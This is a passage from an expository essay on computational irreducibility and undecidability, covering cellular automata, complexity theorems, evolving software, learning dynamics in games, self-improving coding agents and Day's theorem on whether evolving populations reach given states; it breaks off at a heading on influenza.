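The pattern vanishes or never changes under Rules 0, 4, 8 and 12, and is a single sloping line under Rules 2, 6, 16 and 24. Under Rule 158 the row is wide, but for even *n* it just repeats the block 1110 and ends in 1. Only automata like those in the bottom row of the table could be irreducible. The original table prints Rule 90 a second time in that row, but the surrounding discussion is about Rules 30 and 110, so the entry seems to be a misprint for Rule 30.

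They left open the problem of proving that a specific function is irreducible, and suggested some candidates: 2^*n* written in decimal, *n*!, the *n*th prime, a chaotic formula called the logistic map, and Rules 30 and 110. Known algorithms appear to show that the first three are not irreducible.

An enumerating program for 2^*n* has to write out every power up to the last. For *n* = 1000, that is about 150,000 digits, and the total grows as *n*². A program that uses repeated squaring computes only the powers with exponents 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 62, 125, 250, 500 and 1000, using nine squarings and five doublings. These ten powers have about 600 digits in total, and with a fast multiplication method the work grows only a little faster than *n*. So 2^*n* is not irreducible by Zwirn and Delahaye's own theorem.

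A similar trick works for factorials. Multiplying the numbers from 1 to 8 in neighbouring pairs gives 2, 12, 30 and 56. Pairing those in the same way gives 24 and 1,680, and their product is 8!, or 40,320. This method never computes 5!, 6! or 7!. For large *n* it takes far less work than writing out all the earlier factorials, which have about *n*² log *n* digits in total.

Finding the *n*th prime doesn't require a list of the earlier ones, because there are ways to count primes without finding them. To count the primes up to 100, one can start with 100, subtract the number of multiples of each of 2, 3, 5 and 7, add back the number of multiples of each pair of these primes, and subtract the number for each triple: 100 − 117 + 45 − 6 = 22. The numbers left are 1 and 21 primes. Adding 2, 3, 5 and 7 gives 25 primes, and the method requires knowing only those four in advance. Mathematicians have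 used refinements of this idea to count the roughly 1.6 × 10^25 primes below 10^27. To find the *n*th prime, a program can estimate where it lies, count the primes up to that point and then check the numbers nearby. The work grows roughly as *n*^(2/3), while a list of *n* primes has *n* entries.

The logistic map multiplies 4*x* by 1 − *x* to get the next *x*. If a computer keeps a fixed number of digits, the sequence must eventually enter a loop, as Rule 30 does on a ring of cells. After that, the value of *x* at any later step *n* can be found from its position in the loop.

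By 2013 Zwirn had noticed some of this, pointing out that 3^(2*n*) is 3^*n* × 3^*n* and that the numbers in a factorial can be multiplied in any order. He proposed new candidates, again without proof. One of them goes through a list of words and counts how many of the first *n* belong to a given set. He suggested that, in general, the only way to do this is to test every word. But if the words are numbers and the set is the primes, this is the prime-counting problem, which can be solved without testing every number. To show that a candidate of this type is irreducible, one would have to choose a particular set and prove that counting its members has no shortcut.

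Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, still lists Rule 110 and Langton's ant as unproved. The ant walks on a grid of white and black squares, turning left on white and right on black, and changes the colour of each square as it leaves. On an all-white grid, its path looks random for about 10,000 steps. It then builds a straight road by repeating a sequence of 104 steps. The road leads into untouched white squares, so the repetition never ends, and we can calculate the ant's position at step one billion with one division and a little arithmetic. Nobody has proved that the ant ends up building a road from every finite starting pattern. Similarly, Rule 110's pattern from a single black cell looks irregular for nearly 3,000 steps and then becomes repetitive.

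Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, report that no shortcut is known for finding an arbitrary cell of Rule 30. They suggest reading Wolfram's principle as a claim about knowledge, so that "irreducible" means we have no general way to find a shortcut, whether or not one exists. Under that reading, Rule 30 is irreducible for now but could lose the label if someone found a shortcut. Rule 90 would have been irreducible for anyone who had not yet noticed the pattern in its binary digits.

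There is one claimed proof of irreducibility for a physical system. In *The Slowdown Theorem*, Gorard (2018) analyses a Turing machine that can consult an experiment in which a classical particle scatters off a sharp wedge, and argues that the combined system must be irreducible. The result depends on the machine getting answers from the experiment, so it does not carry over to a process like Rule 30, which uses only its own short rule.

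### What is proved about speed

Wolfram gives a separate argument for universal systems, those that can emulate any other. Such a system can emulate any forecaster, so if a forecaster could always outrun it, the system would "have to be able to outrun itself". The conclusion is roughly right, but a machine can outrun itself to some extent, and theorems about Turing machines were needed to establish how far.

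The linear speed-up theorem shows that for any Turing machine with several tapes that takes *T* steps on an input of length *n*, another machine does the same job in ε*T* + *n* steps, where ε can be any positive number, however small. Each symbol of the faster machine stands for a whole block of the old ones, so one of its steps does the work of many, but it needs a bigger table of instructions. A rule that carries out ten steps of Rule 30 at once has to look at 21 cells, so its table has 2^21 entries, or about two million. Wolfram says that such a rule may not reduce the real effort at all, so a shortcut has to save more than a constant factor to count.

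The time hierarchy theorem shows that larger savings are sometimes impossible. In the version that Zwirn and Delahaye quote, some problems can be solved in about *n*² log² *n* steps but not in *n*². The proof adds a clock to program D from the halting proof. The new program runs a given program on that program's own text for a limited number of steps, then outputs the opposite answer. As before, no program that finishes within the limit can give the same answers as the new program. The logarithms appear because simulating a program takes longer than running it.

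The same trick produces an artificial process that provably has no substantial shortcut. The process has a flag that is either black or white, and it runs in rounds, with round *r* ending at step 2^*r*. At the start of each round, it takes the next program from a list on which every program appears infinitely often. It spends the round simulating that program on the question "what colour is the flag at step 2^*r*?" If the program answers before the round ends, the process gives the flag the opposite colour at step 2^*r*. Otherwise, it makes the flag white.

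The process simulates the forecaster and does the opposite of what it predicts, so a forecaster that is always right can never finish in time in any of its own rounds. Each round takes up half of all the steps so far, and simulation adds only a logarithmic factor to the running time, so at infinitely many steps a correct forecaster needs nearly as much time as the process itself. This proves that the process is irreducible by the test of speed alone. As far as anyone knows, Rule 30 does not work this way, and nobody has a similar proof for it.

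The hierarchy theorem also repairs Wolfram's argument. A universal machine with several tapes can run any other machine with only a logarithmic slowdown. If a faster version of the universal machine saved much more than that slowdown on every input, it would speed up every program, including those for problems that have no faster solution. Zwirn and Delahaye conclude that nobody can speed up a universal machine by more than a factor of about log² *n*. This limit applies to speedups on every input and does not rule out a faster method for many inputs, or even nearly all.

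Some artificial problems have no fastest program. Blum proved in his speed-up theorem that every program that solves such a problem is much slower than some other program that also solves it. Irreducibility is hard to state for these problems because there is no best time to compare a simulation with. Zwirn excludes them by assuming that a fastest program exists, up to a constant factor.

The strongest result about a simple cellular automaton concerns parallel computing. The class P consists of the problems that a program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, *n*. The P-complete problems are the problems in P that are hardest to split among many processors. If a large but reasonable number of processors could solve just one of them in a time that grows like a power of log *n*, they could do the same for every problem in P. Most computer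 scientists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved it impossible.

Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting Rule 110 from an arbitrary starting row is P-complete, as *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) reports. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) explains why this was a surprise. Matthew Cook had shown earlier that Rule 110 can simulate any Turing machine, but researchers assumed that the simulation required exponential time until Neary and Woods showed that polynomial time is enough. If the simulation did require exponential time, a forecaster could have taken an easy shortcut for those starting rows by reading off which computation the row encodes and running it directly.

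A polynomial overhead also allows a shortcut. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* constructs deliberately slow automata that take *n*^*k* steps to simulate *n* steps of a Turing machine, for any chosen *k*. Predicting them is still P-complete. But if *k* is 3 and the starting row encodes such a machine, a forecaster who runs the machine directly needs about a hundred steps instead of a million. P-completeness is therefore evidence against enormous savings from parallel computing, but little evidence about whether someone can find row *n* in much less time than a simulation takes.

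### From "Turing-complete" to "no shortcut"

People often go straight from Turing-completeness to irreducibility. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a machine-learning paper about problems that can only be solved one step after another, notes that Rule 110 is Turing-complete and infers that finding a cell in row *N* "requires simulating each step in sequence, without shortcuts". That conclusion needs at least four premises:

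1. From a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation.
2. Some computations have no substantial shortcut.
3. Rule 110 does not waste many steps when it carries them out.
4. The starting row that the forecaster cares about encodes a computation of this kind.

Cook proved premise 1. The suitable starting rows have a central pattern between two others that repeat forever to the left and right. They encode a cyclic tag system, a simple machine that repeatedly deletes the first symbol of a string and, depending on that symbol, may add a block from a fixed list to the end. Some cyclic tag system can simulate a universal Turing machine. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) points out that Cook specified the encoder but did not fully specify how to decode the result or how many steps of Rule 110 each simulated step takes. So even the proof of Turing-completeness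 depends on someone preparing the row and interpreting the result.

Premise 2 follows from the time hierarchy theorem, and the process with the flag is an example. Premise 3 is true only in a weak sense. Suppose, for illustration, that Rule 110 needed *t*³ steps to carry out *t* steps of computation. The hard cases would then rule out only forecasts that find row *N* in far fewer steps than the cube root of *N*. For *N* = 1,000,000,000 the cube root is 1,000, so a forecaster could still take far fewer steps than the automaton.

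The first three premises show that no single method gets further ahead than this *for every starting row*. This result extends to a particular row, such as the one with a single black cell, only if premise 4 holds, and Turing-completeness gives no reason to believe it does. Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence is meant to supply a reason by claiming that typical simple starting states already lead to sophisticated computation. But the principle is a conjecture, and under Rule 110 the single black cell eventually produces a repetitive pattern.

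Zenil and colleagues raise the related difficulty that the usual complexity classes describe how running time grows with the length of the input, so a machine with one fixed input does not belong to any class. The step number can serve as the input instead, as it does in the process with the flag, but the forecaster then has to prove something about that particular run.

In the Game of Life, an ordinary case can be much easier to predict than the worst case. The game is a cellular automaton on a square grid, where a dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. It is Turing-complete, and Zwirn notes that no algorithm can predict for every pattern whether it will eventually die out. But a glider, a group of five living cells, is easy to predict. It moves one square diagonally every four steps, so after four million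 steps it is a million squares further along. Another predictable pattern, the glider gun, sends out a new glider every 30 steps.

The HashLife algorithm, which Bill Gosper published in 1984, exploits such regularities without anyone having to identify them first. It divides the grid into squares and stores identical squares only once. For a square with sides of 1,024 cells, it also stores what the middle 512 by 512 cells will look like 256 steps later. Nothing outside the square can affect that result, because an influence travels at most one cell per step. HashLife assembles the result for each square from the results for smaller ones, and each time the side doubles, so does the number of steps it can advance at once. After a trillion steps, a glider gun has about 33 billion gliders in flight. Updating them all step by step would be impractical, but the stream repeats the same short stretch,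 so HashLife reaches that step quickly on an ordinary computer.

On patterns with little repetition, HashLife finds few squares it has already computed, and the bookkeeping makes it slower than plain simulation. Since the Game of Life is Turing-complete, some starting pattern makes it run the process with the flag. On that pattern, the overhead of running the process in the Game of Life limits how much faster than plain simulation any method can be, including HashLife.

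## Whether evolving and learning systems can carry out any computation

The results about halting and shortcuts apply to an evolving or learning process only if the process itself can carry out any computation. Having Turing-complete parts is not enough. Suppose a contest runs a million Python programs for one second each and gives a prize to the program that prints the largest number. Python is Turing-complete, but anyone can find the winner with a million seconds of computing, about twelve days, because the contest stops each program after one second, so the program's long-run behaviour cannot affect the result.

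The process itself is Turing-complete only if, for any Turing machine M, someone can choose a starting state from which the process carries out M's steps and enters a recognisable kind of state exactly when M halts. This requires unlimited memory, and errors must not corrupt the computation.

### Programs that evolve

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra in 1990. It is a block of computer memory in which short programs copy themselves. Ray's first program had 80 instructions, and the block held 60,000. Copying errors and random changes to the memory produce variants, and when space runs out a routine called the reaper removes programs, usually the oldest. Ray gave the programs no task, so selection favours whatever copies itself fastest. One variant that evolved was a 45-instruction parasite that had lost its copying routine and used its neighbours' instead.

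In Avida, which Charles Ofria, Christoph Adami and Titus Brown began in 1993, each program has its own memory and can receive extra processing time for useful work. In an experiment that Lenski, Ofria and colleagues published in 2003, programs were rewarded for performing any of nine logical operations. The hardest, EQU, compares two numbers bit by bit and marks the places where they agree. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine operations were rewarded, but in none when it was the only one rewarded.

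Carlo Maley proved in 1994 that Tierra's programming language is Turing-complete, and Avida's is too. But neither system lets an organism run forever. Under Avida's usual settings, an organism dies after executing 20 instructions for each instruction in its genome. A forecaster can therefore run an organism with 100 instructions for 2,000 steps to find out whether it will ever reproduce.

A computation can outlive the organisms running it if it passes from parent to child. A program that builds its offspring piece by piece could write M's tape, advanced by one step, into the child's genome. If copying is perfect, memory is unlimited and the line never dies out, an organism carrying M's halted state will appear if and only if M halts. No algorithm can predict for every starting organism whether such a descendant will appear.

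This relay computes through inheritance alone, without selection. In the population described earlier, the environment computed by removing every child that M's instructions had not produced. In Tierra, selection would probably destroy the relay, because a line that spends time updating a tape copies itself more slowly than a rival that has dropped the tape. An experimenter could make Avida's environment reward each correct step of M, but the nine rewards used in 2003 did not do this. Nobody seems to have shown that selection carries out arbitrary computations in an ordinary run of either system.

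Organisms in software can evolve without executing instructions. *Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) describes a model whose organisms are connected patterns of cells on a grid. A hash function scores each pattern by turning it into a fixed but arbitrary number. When two patterns compete, the one with the higher score copies itself over the other, with occasional mutations. The patterns grow larger and keep adapting although none of them runs a program, so continuing adaptation is not evidence that a system is Turing-complete.

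### Learning in games

The strongest proof about a learning process concerns replicator dynamics, a standard model of both learning and natural selection. A game has a list of strategies and a table of payoffs for every pair of them. The state is the share of the population that plays each strategy or, for a learner, the probability of choosing it. Each share changes at the rate

share × (the strategy's payoff − the average payoff).

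Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and half the population plays rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors. Paper's average score is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, rock's is −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1 and scissors' is −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2. The average across the population is 0, so paper's share rises at a rate of 0.09, while rock's falls at 0.05 and scissors' at 0.04.

The three shares in this game cycle forever, and their product never changes. It starts at 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03. If scissors fell to 10%, the other two shares would add up to 0.9 and multiply to at most 0.45 × 0.45, so the product of all three would be at most about 0.02. We therefore know, without running a simulation, that scissors will never fall to 10%.

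Other games are much less tidy. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, proved that replicator dynamics can imitate essentially any smooth system on a bounded region, as closely as desired and for as long as desired, if the designer picks the right game. The construction has four steps:

1. Approximate the system's equations with polynomials.
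2. Treat the variables as the sizes of species in an ecosystem, and add a term that pulls the total towards 1.
3. Remove products of variables by adding species. If a growth rate depends on *x*₁ × *x*₂, let *u* stand for this product. The relative growth rate of *u* is the sum of the growth rates of *x*₁ and *x*₂, so *u* can join the ecosystem as one more species.
4. Use a known change of variables to turn the ecosystem into replicator dynamics with one extra strategy.

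The Lorenz system, a famous chaotic model with three variables, can be turned into a game with 11 strategies. Its equations are already polynomials, so replicator dynamics in this game reproduces the system exactly. Replicator dynamics also has a "no regret" guarantee, which means that in the long run a player does on average at least as well as with the best single strategy in hindsight. The Lorenz game meets this guarantee while the strategies' shares wander chaotically, so a no-regret guarantee is almost no help in predicting what happens from day to day.

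An approximation that is accurate only for a fixed time cannot settle whether something will ever happen. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, removed this restriction by starting from a system built by Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda and Daniel Peralta-Salas. That system moves on a 17-dimensional sphere according to polynomials of degree 58 and simulates a universal Turing machine exactly. Because it is already polynomial, no approximation is needed. They obtained a single game for which no algorithm can determine, from an arbitrary starting mix of strategies, whether the shares will ever enter a given region.

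Their upper limit on the number of strategies in this game is about 1.25 × 10^17, though they expect far fewer would be enough. The dynamics never add a strategy, because a strategy whose share is zero stays at zero. The game therefore proves that competition among a fixed set of types can compute, but it does not model the invention of new types.

The paper also concludes that no algorithm can decide in general whether learning converges to an equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by switching strategy, on the grounds that convergence is a special case of reachability. But a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable, as halting within a million steps is. The proof covers regions that encode a halted machine, and a further argument would be needed to show that an equilibrium can encode one. The paper's conclusion about no-regret learning in general rests only on replicator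 dynamics belonging to that class, so it leaves open what other members, such as gradient descent, can compute.

Computers learn in discrete steps, and the discrete version of replicator dynamics is an algorithm called multiplicative weights. The gap between the two versions can grow exponentially with time. If the designer knows in advance how many steps of M matter, they can make the learning steps small enough to keep the gap harmless. Without such a limit, this method fails, so whether multiplicative weights is Turing-complete remained an open question.

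Bournez (2026), in *One Polynomial Field for Every Euler Step and the Flow*, has since shown that the error need not grow exponentially. For any Turing machine that always halts, he constructs a polynomial rule that carries out the same computation in continuous time and in steps of any size up to 1. But he designed these rules specifically for this purpose, and he still lists the game result as covering only bounded computations in discrete time.

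Neural networks also show the difference between what a material can compute and what the process shaping it can compute. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in 1995 that recurrent networks, which feed their output back into themselves, are Turing-complete. *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that their proof stores the Turing machine's whole tape in one number, which requires extreme precision. Their result concerns running a network. For training, the same paper reports that Abbe and Sandon showed in 2020 how to choose a network's initial weights so that ordinary training emulates any given circuit. A circuit is finite, so this covers only bounded computations, and the designer puts the algorithm into the weights before training starts.

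### Software that rewrites itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, a design Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003. The Gödel machine would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change increased its expected utility. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes how the Darwin version replaces the proof with tests. Its agents cannot edit the loop that manages the archive or the mechanism that writes the instructions for each self-modification. People designed that mechanism by hand for coding tasks. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes one of the successors that make the mechanism editable.

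One successor, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, chooses which agent to modify based on how well the agent's descendants perform, since a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure is enough to simulate the original Gödel machine. But the true value depends on descendants that do not exist yet, so knowing it requires forecasting the process. In practice, the system estimates it from the descendants produced so far.

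Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, report some of the strongest results among the successors. Earlier systems usually show an agent the record of one failed attempt at one task and ask it to improve its own code. The Mendel version adds two kinds of comparison:

- An agent studies its attempts at several tasks, to separate a recurring weakness from bad luck on one of them.
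- An agent studies another agent's attempt at the same task. If the other succeeded, the difference suggests what to change. The system does not paste in the other agent's code.

Evolving only the code around the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised its score on Polyglot, a set of 225 programming tasks, from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same evolved code scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the improvement was not specific to one model. Because the score cannot exceed 100%, it cannot measure whether novelty would continue.

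Liu and colleagues also prove that their comparisons speed up progress in a simplified model. In this model, an agent is a string of *L* bits, each right or wrong, and a task succeeds if the *k* bits it depends on are all right. With *L* = 100, *k* = 5 and 20 wrong bits, an agent passes about 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the tasks. When a task fails, any of its five bits could be the cause. If a second failed task shares only two of these bits and the same wrong bit caused both failures, the cause must be one of those two. The next repair is then more likely to change a wrong bit.

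Progress in the model is predictable because the model has a fixed best string and only 2^*L* possible agents. Real agents are Python programs, which have neither limit, so the theorem does not apply to them.

An idealised Darwin Gödel Machine can carry out any computation in the same way as a line of organisms in Tierra. Its first agent could store the tape of a Turing machine M in a code comment and advance M by one step whenever it makes a child. The comment does not affect the tests, so the loop keeps the child. Each agent does only a little work, so time limits on individual agents do not matter. With unlimited storage and a language model that never damages the routine, an agent with M's halted state will eventually appear if and only if M halts.

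This computation would be extremely slow. If the loop picks each parent at random from the whole archive, the longest line of descent after *n* rounds has only about 2.7 × ln *n* generations, so M would take about 10^16 rounds to reach its hundredth step. The question "will it ever?" is still undecidable. But, as with the deliberately slow cellular automata, a forecaster who recognised M in the comment could run it directly, so the construction does not show that the system is computationally irreducible.

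### Finite memory

Real machines lack the unlimited memory that these constructions need, so their runs must eventually halt or repeat, like Rule 30 on a ring of cells. A deterministic machine with *S* bits of memory must do so within 2^*S* steps (Braverman, Schneider and Rojas, 2019, *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems*).

Reachability is decidable for a deterministic machine with finite memory. One kilobyte is 8,192 bits, which allows 2^8192 or about 10^2466 states. A forecaster can simulate the machine for that many steps, using one more kilobyte to count them, but at a billion steps a second the run could take about 10^2449 years. Running two copies, one twice as fast as the other, takes less time if the process soon starts repeating. If the copies are ever in the same state after the start, the process has entered its loop, and the faster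 copy has already visited every state that will ever occur.

Complexity theory makes "decidable but hopeless" more precise. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve, in any amount of time, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. One such problem is bounded reachability, which means deciding whether a program will ever reach a certain state, given the program and the full contents of its limited memory. The method with the counter solves it.

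Bounded reachability is also PSPACE-hard, which means that every problem in PSPACE can quickly be translated into it. Each such problem has a program that solves it within the memory limit, and the answer for a given input is "yes" exactly when that program, started on the input with enough blank memory, reaches its "yes" state. Whether it reaches that state is a bounded reachability question that takes little time to write down. A fast general method for bounded reachability would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly, including all the problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

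So when memory is finite, the limit on forecasting rests on a conjecture about how running time grows, rather than on a proof that forecasting is impossible. Many one-kilobyte programs are still easy to forecast.

Prediction can be hard even when the rule is fixed. Bournez gives a single polynomial rule for which predicting the settled output after step *N* is PSPACE-complete, where only the starting state, the precision and *N* vary. The problem is hard because it can require looking exponentially far ahead. *N* is written in binary, so 100 digits can stand for about 10^30 steps. If *N* is instead written as one mark per step, the problem is in P, because simulation then takes polynomial time in the length of the input.

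Finite machines stay within PSPACE even when they use randomness. Braverman and colleagues point out that a randomised machine with *S* bits moves between at most 2^*S* states with fixed probabilities, and that a program can compute the long-run frequencies of those states using memory polynomial in *S*.

Some physicists conclude that undecidability has little practical importance. Moore disagrees, and told Quanta Magazine that it is "sort of solipsistic" to deny infinite problems because life is finite. Others argue that forecasters depend on infinite models. Climate scientists, for example, treat the ocean as a continuous fluid because nobody can follow every molecule. This is a reason to study undecidability in the models, but it does not make any question about the finite ocean undecidable.

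### Noise

Another objection is that random errors can defeat constructions that store a tape in the digits of a number. In Moore's maps, each digit of the state 0.3141592... stores one symbol. If every step adds a random error of about a millionth, the digits beyond the sixth place are meaningless. Each move of the tape to the left brings another of these digits into the readable part, so a machine that later reads its seventh symbol gets only noise.

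Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, studied how noise affects whether a system's long-run distribution can be computed. For a system that moves within a bounded region of fixed dimension, this distribution is the fraction of time the state spends in each part of the region. Without noise, there are simple one-dimensional rules for which no algorithm can compute any such distribution. With noise, the state moves at each step to where the rule sends it and then scatters randomly within a distance ε. They proved that the long-run distributions of these noisy systems are computable for almost every ε.

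Noise helps forecasting because it erases information about the system's starting state. Suppose a system stores one bit, and each step has a 1% chance of flipping it. After *n* steps, the chance that the bit matches its starting value is ½ + ½ × 0.98^*n*. This is about 57% after 100 steps and almost 50% after 500. The bit's value at step 500 is unpredictable, but in the long run it will be 0 half the time, whatever its starting value.

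If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and the rule is well behaved, extra digits of precision below the noise level take little computation. But the computation time also depends on ε, and it can be so long that a computable problem is impractical to solve. The later work by Braverman, Schneider and Rojas gives a guaranteed forgetting time of around *e* raised to the power 1/ε², which for ε = 0.01 is about 10^4343 steps.

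A noisy system still has some memory. On a line of length 1 with noise of a millionth, about a million positions are distinguishable, which is enough to store about 20 bits. On the 17-dimensional sphere behind the universal game, a rough count gives 17 × 20 = 340 bits, which is enough for a small computation but not for every computation. Real populations have a more basic limit. They consist of whole individuals, so a population needs at least 10^17 members to have one for every strategy in a game of the size that the proof allows.

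These theorems do not cover systems whose storage can grow. Braverman and colleagues mention an ordinary computer with unlimited storage as a robust exception, since each new memory cell adds another dimension. The computer scientist Peter Gács studied whether noise-proof computation is possible in cellular automata, where every cell can make errors. Masumori, Sinapayen and Ikegami (2024), in *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton*, note that automata such as the Game of Life are generally vulnerable to noise, but that Gács designed a one-dimensional automaton that continually repairs itself. It works if errors are rare enough. Their claim that it withstands any amount of noise cannot be literally true, because noise that scrambled every cell at every step would erase everything. The automaton also needs an infinite row of cells, since, as *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* states,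 every finite noisy automaton eventually loses all information about its starting state.

Genomes resemble a computer's memory more than Moore's digits do, because they consist of separate symbols and can grow longer. But without repair, errors build up quickly. Suppose a line of organisms in Avida carries a tape of 100 instructions, each with a 0.25% chance of being miscopied per generation, a rate similar to those in Avida experiments. The tape has a 78% chance of surviving one generation intact and about a one in 70 billion chance of surviving 100. A reliable tape would need spare copies and a way to compare them.

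### Which systems qualify

The table lists what each process can compute and the assumptions that this requires.

| Process | What it can compute | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tierra and Avida | Anything, by passing a tape from parent to child | Unlimited memory, perfect copying, a purpose-built organism whose line survives |
| The population whose environment allows only M's edits | Anything, by selection | Genomes of unlimited length, an environment that contains M's instructions |
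| Replicator dynamics | Anything, in one specially built game | Exact shares, continuous time, no noise |
| Multiplicative weights | Bounded computations | Step size chosen for the length of the computation |
| Training a neural network | Any finite circuit | Initial weights chosen for that circuit |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Anything, by passing a tape from agent to agent | Unlimited storage and rounds, a purpose-built first agent, no damage to its routine |

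Nobody has shown that a natural population belongs in this table. For the *E. coli* in Lenski's flasks, we lack a way to choose the bacteria and their medium so that successive generations carry out the steps of an arbitrary machine. Memory is not the immediate obstacle, because the genome has about 4.6 million letters, each worth two bits. Cells compute when they regulate their genes, but this does not show that their evolution computes.

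## Whether an evolving population will ever reach a given state

The constructions described so far concern whether one kind of variant will appear from different starting populations. An epidemiologist instead has one evolving virus and a great many possible futures to ask about. In *Computability, Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and an inherent limit*, Day (2011) supposed that a forecaster has a perfect model, which gives the next state of a population from the present one. He asked whether the forecaster could then determine, for every conceivable state, whether the population will ever reach it. He proved that some method can do this if and only if evolution is "progressive", in a sense that he defines.

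### From genomes to whole numbers

Day models a well-mixed population with a maximum size. Each member carries a single piece of DNA, which can mutate and grow to any length. The state is the number of members with each sequence, and Day notes that it can also include the environment.

Because DNA is a string of separate letters, all possible sequences can be listed, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. Let 1 stand for an empty place in the population, 2 for the sequence A, 3 for C, 4 for G, 5 for T, 6 for AA and so on. A population of at most two members is then a pair of numbers, and the pairs can be listed in order of their sum: (1, 1), (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 2), (1, 4), (2, 3) and so on. The empty population is state 1, a lone member with sequence A is state 2, and two such members are state 4. The same method works for any maximum population size.

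In the appendices of his preprint (2011), Day used a different numbering that does not quite work. It gives the letters A, C, G and T the values 0 to 3, raises the *n*th prime to the value of the *n*th letter, and multiplies the results. The sequences C and CA then both get the number 2, and no sequence gets 16. The theorem needs only some numbering that works, so this error does not affect it.

With the states numbered, evolution is a function on whole numbers. If *E*(*n*) is the number of the state at generation *n*, there is a rule *G* such that *E*(*n* + 1) = *G*(*E*(*n*)). Day assumes that a computer can calculate *G*. His reasons are that biological processes seem to be mechanical and that biologists model evolution on computers. The proof uses no other assumptions about biology, and Day says the theorem holds for any process of this form on an infinite list of separate states.

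He then defines two terms:

- Evolution is *open-ended* if no state ever recurs. For a deterministic process, this means that it visits infinitely many states, because a single recurrence would start a loop.
- Evolution is *progressive* if some computable, one-to-one renumbering of all the states makes the number rise in every generation.

The rising number need not measure fitness, body size or anything else biologists would recognise, because Day wanted to allow for quantities nobody has thought of yet. He also wanted the definition to specify the quantity in advance, since looking for trends in the historical record means fitting a hypothesis to data already seen.

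### The theorem and its proof

For an open-ended process, the question of whether the population will ever reach state *x* is decidable over all *x* if and only if the process is progressive.

Suppose first that the process is progressive. We can find out whether *x* will occur by looking up its new number and running the model until the current state's number equals or exceeds it. If the two are equal, *x* has occurred. If the current state's number is larger, *x* will never occur, because the numbers never decrease. The number rises by at least one per generation, so the run takes no more generations than *x*'s new number, which is a computable limit of a kind that does not exist for the halting problem.

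The deadline can be absurdly late. In the list of DNA sequences above, each sequence of 800 letters has a number with 482 digits.

For the other direction, suppose that some method decides for every *x* whether it will occur. The task is to construct a renumbering that rises. Take a made-up process that starts at state 3 and has this rule: if the number is a multiple of 3, subtract 2, and otherwise add 5. It visits

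3, 1, 6, 4, 9, 7, 12, 10, ...

These numbers go up and down, but it is easy to decide whether the process ever reaches a given state, because it misses exactly those numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Day's construction goes through the states in order. It gives each state that never occurs the next unused odd number, and it gives the state that occurs at step *i* the *i*th even number, 2*i*.

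```
old number      1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9
occurs at step  2   -   1   4   -   3   6   -   5
new number      4   1   2   8   3   6  12   5  10
```

With the new numbers, the process visits the states numbered 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and so on, so it is progressive. State 5 now has the number 3, and the run goes straight from 2 to 4, which confirms that state 5 never occurs.

A computer can number the states this way for any process that meets the assumption. The decision method determines whether a state ever occurs, and if it does, running the model shows when. If only finitely many states never occur, there are too few of them to fill the odd numbers. Those states can instead take the lowest numbers, and all the others can take the numbers that follow, in order of appearance.

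Constructing the renumbering requires the answers that it would help a forecaster find, so this half of the theorem supplies no new forecasting method. Day doubts that the theorem will be easy to use to establish either property from the other. He suggests that some readers may prefer to take the theorem as a definition of progressive evolution.

### A process that is not progressive

Day proves that some processes are not progressive. If all of them were, the theorem would have little interest. His argument works with any list of numbers that a computer can generate but for which no algorithm can decide whether a given number is on it, such as the list of numbers that encode halting programs.

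All programs that take no input can be numbered and run by a single search. The search runs program 1 for one step, then programs 1 and 2 for two steps each, then programs 1 to 3 for three steps each, and so on, recording each program when it first sees it halt. We can then define a process whose state is the number of one program and which visits the halting programs in the order the search records them. To get from program *p* to the next state, the rule repeats the search from the beginning until it records *p*, then continues until it records another program.

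Each state determines the next and no state recurs, so the process is open-ended. It reaches state *p* if and only if program *p* halts, and no algorithm can decide for every *p* whether it does. By the theorem, no computable renumbering of the states makes their numbers increase at every step.

No generation of bacteria could carry out this rule, because the work per step keeps growing. But a Turing machine can do the same search in small steps, with its tape as part of the state, and clear everything except *p* from the tape whenever it finds a new program. Whether the machine will ever reach the state in which it has found *p* is then just as undecidable. An environment that allows only the edits the machine would make, like the one described earlier, could make a population of genomes run it.

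Non-progressive evolution is therefore possible in principle, but the theorem does not help determine whether influenza or any other natural population evolves this way.

### Influenza

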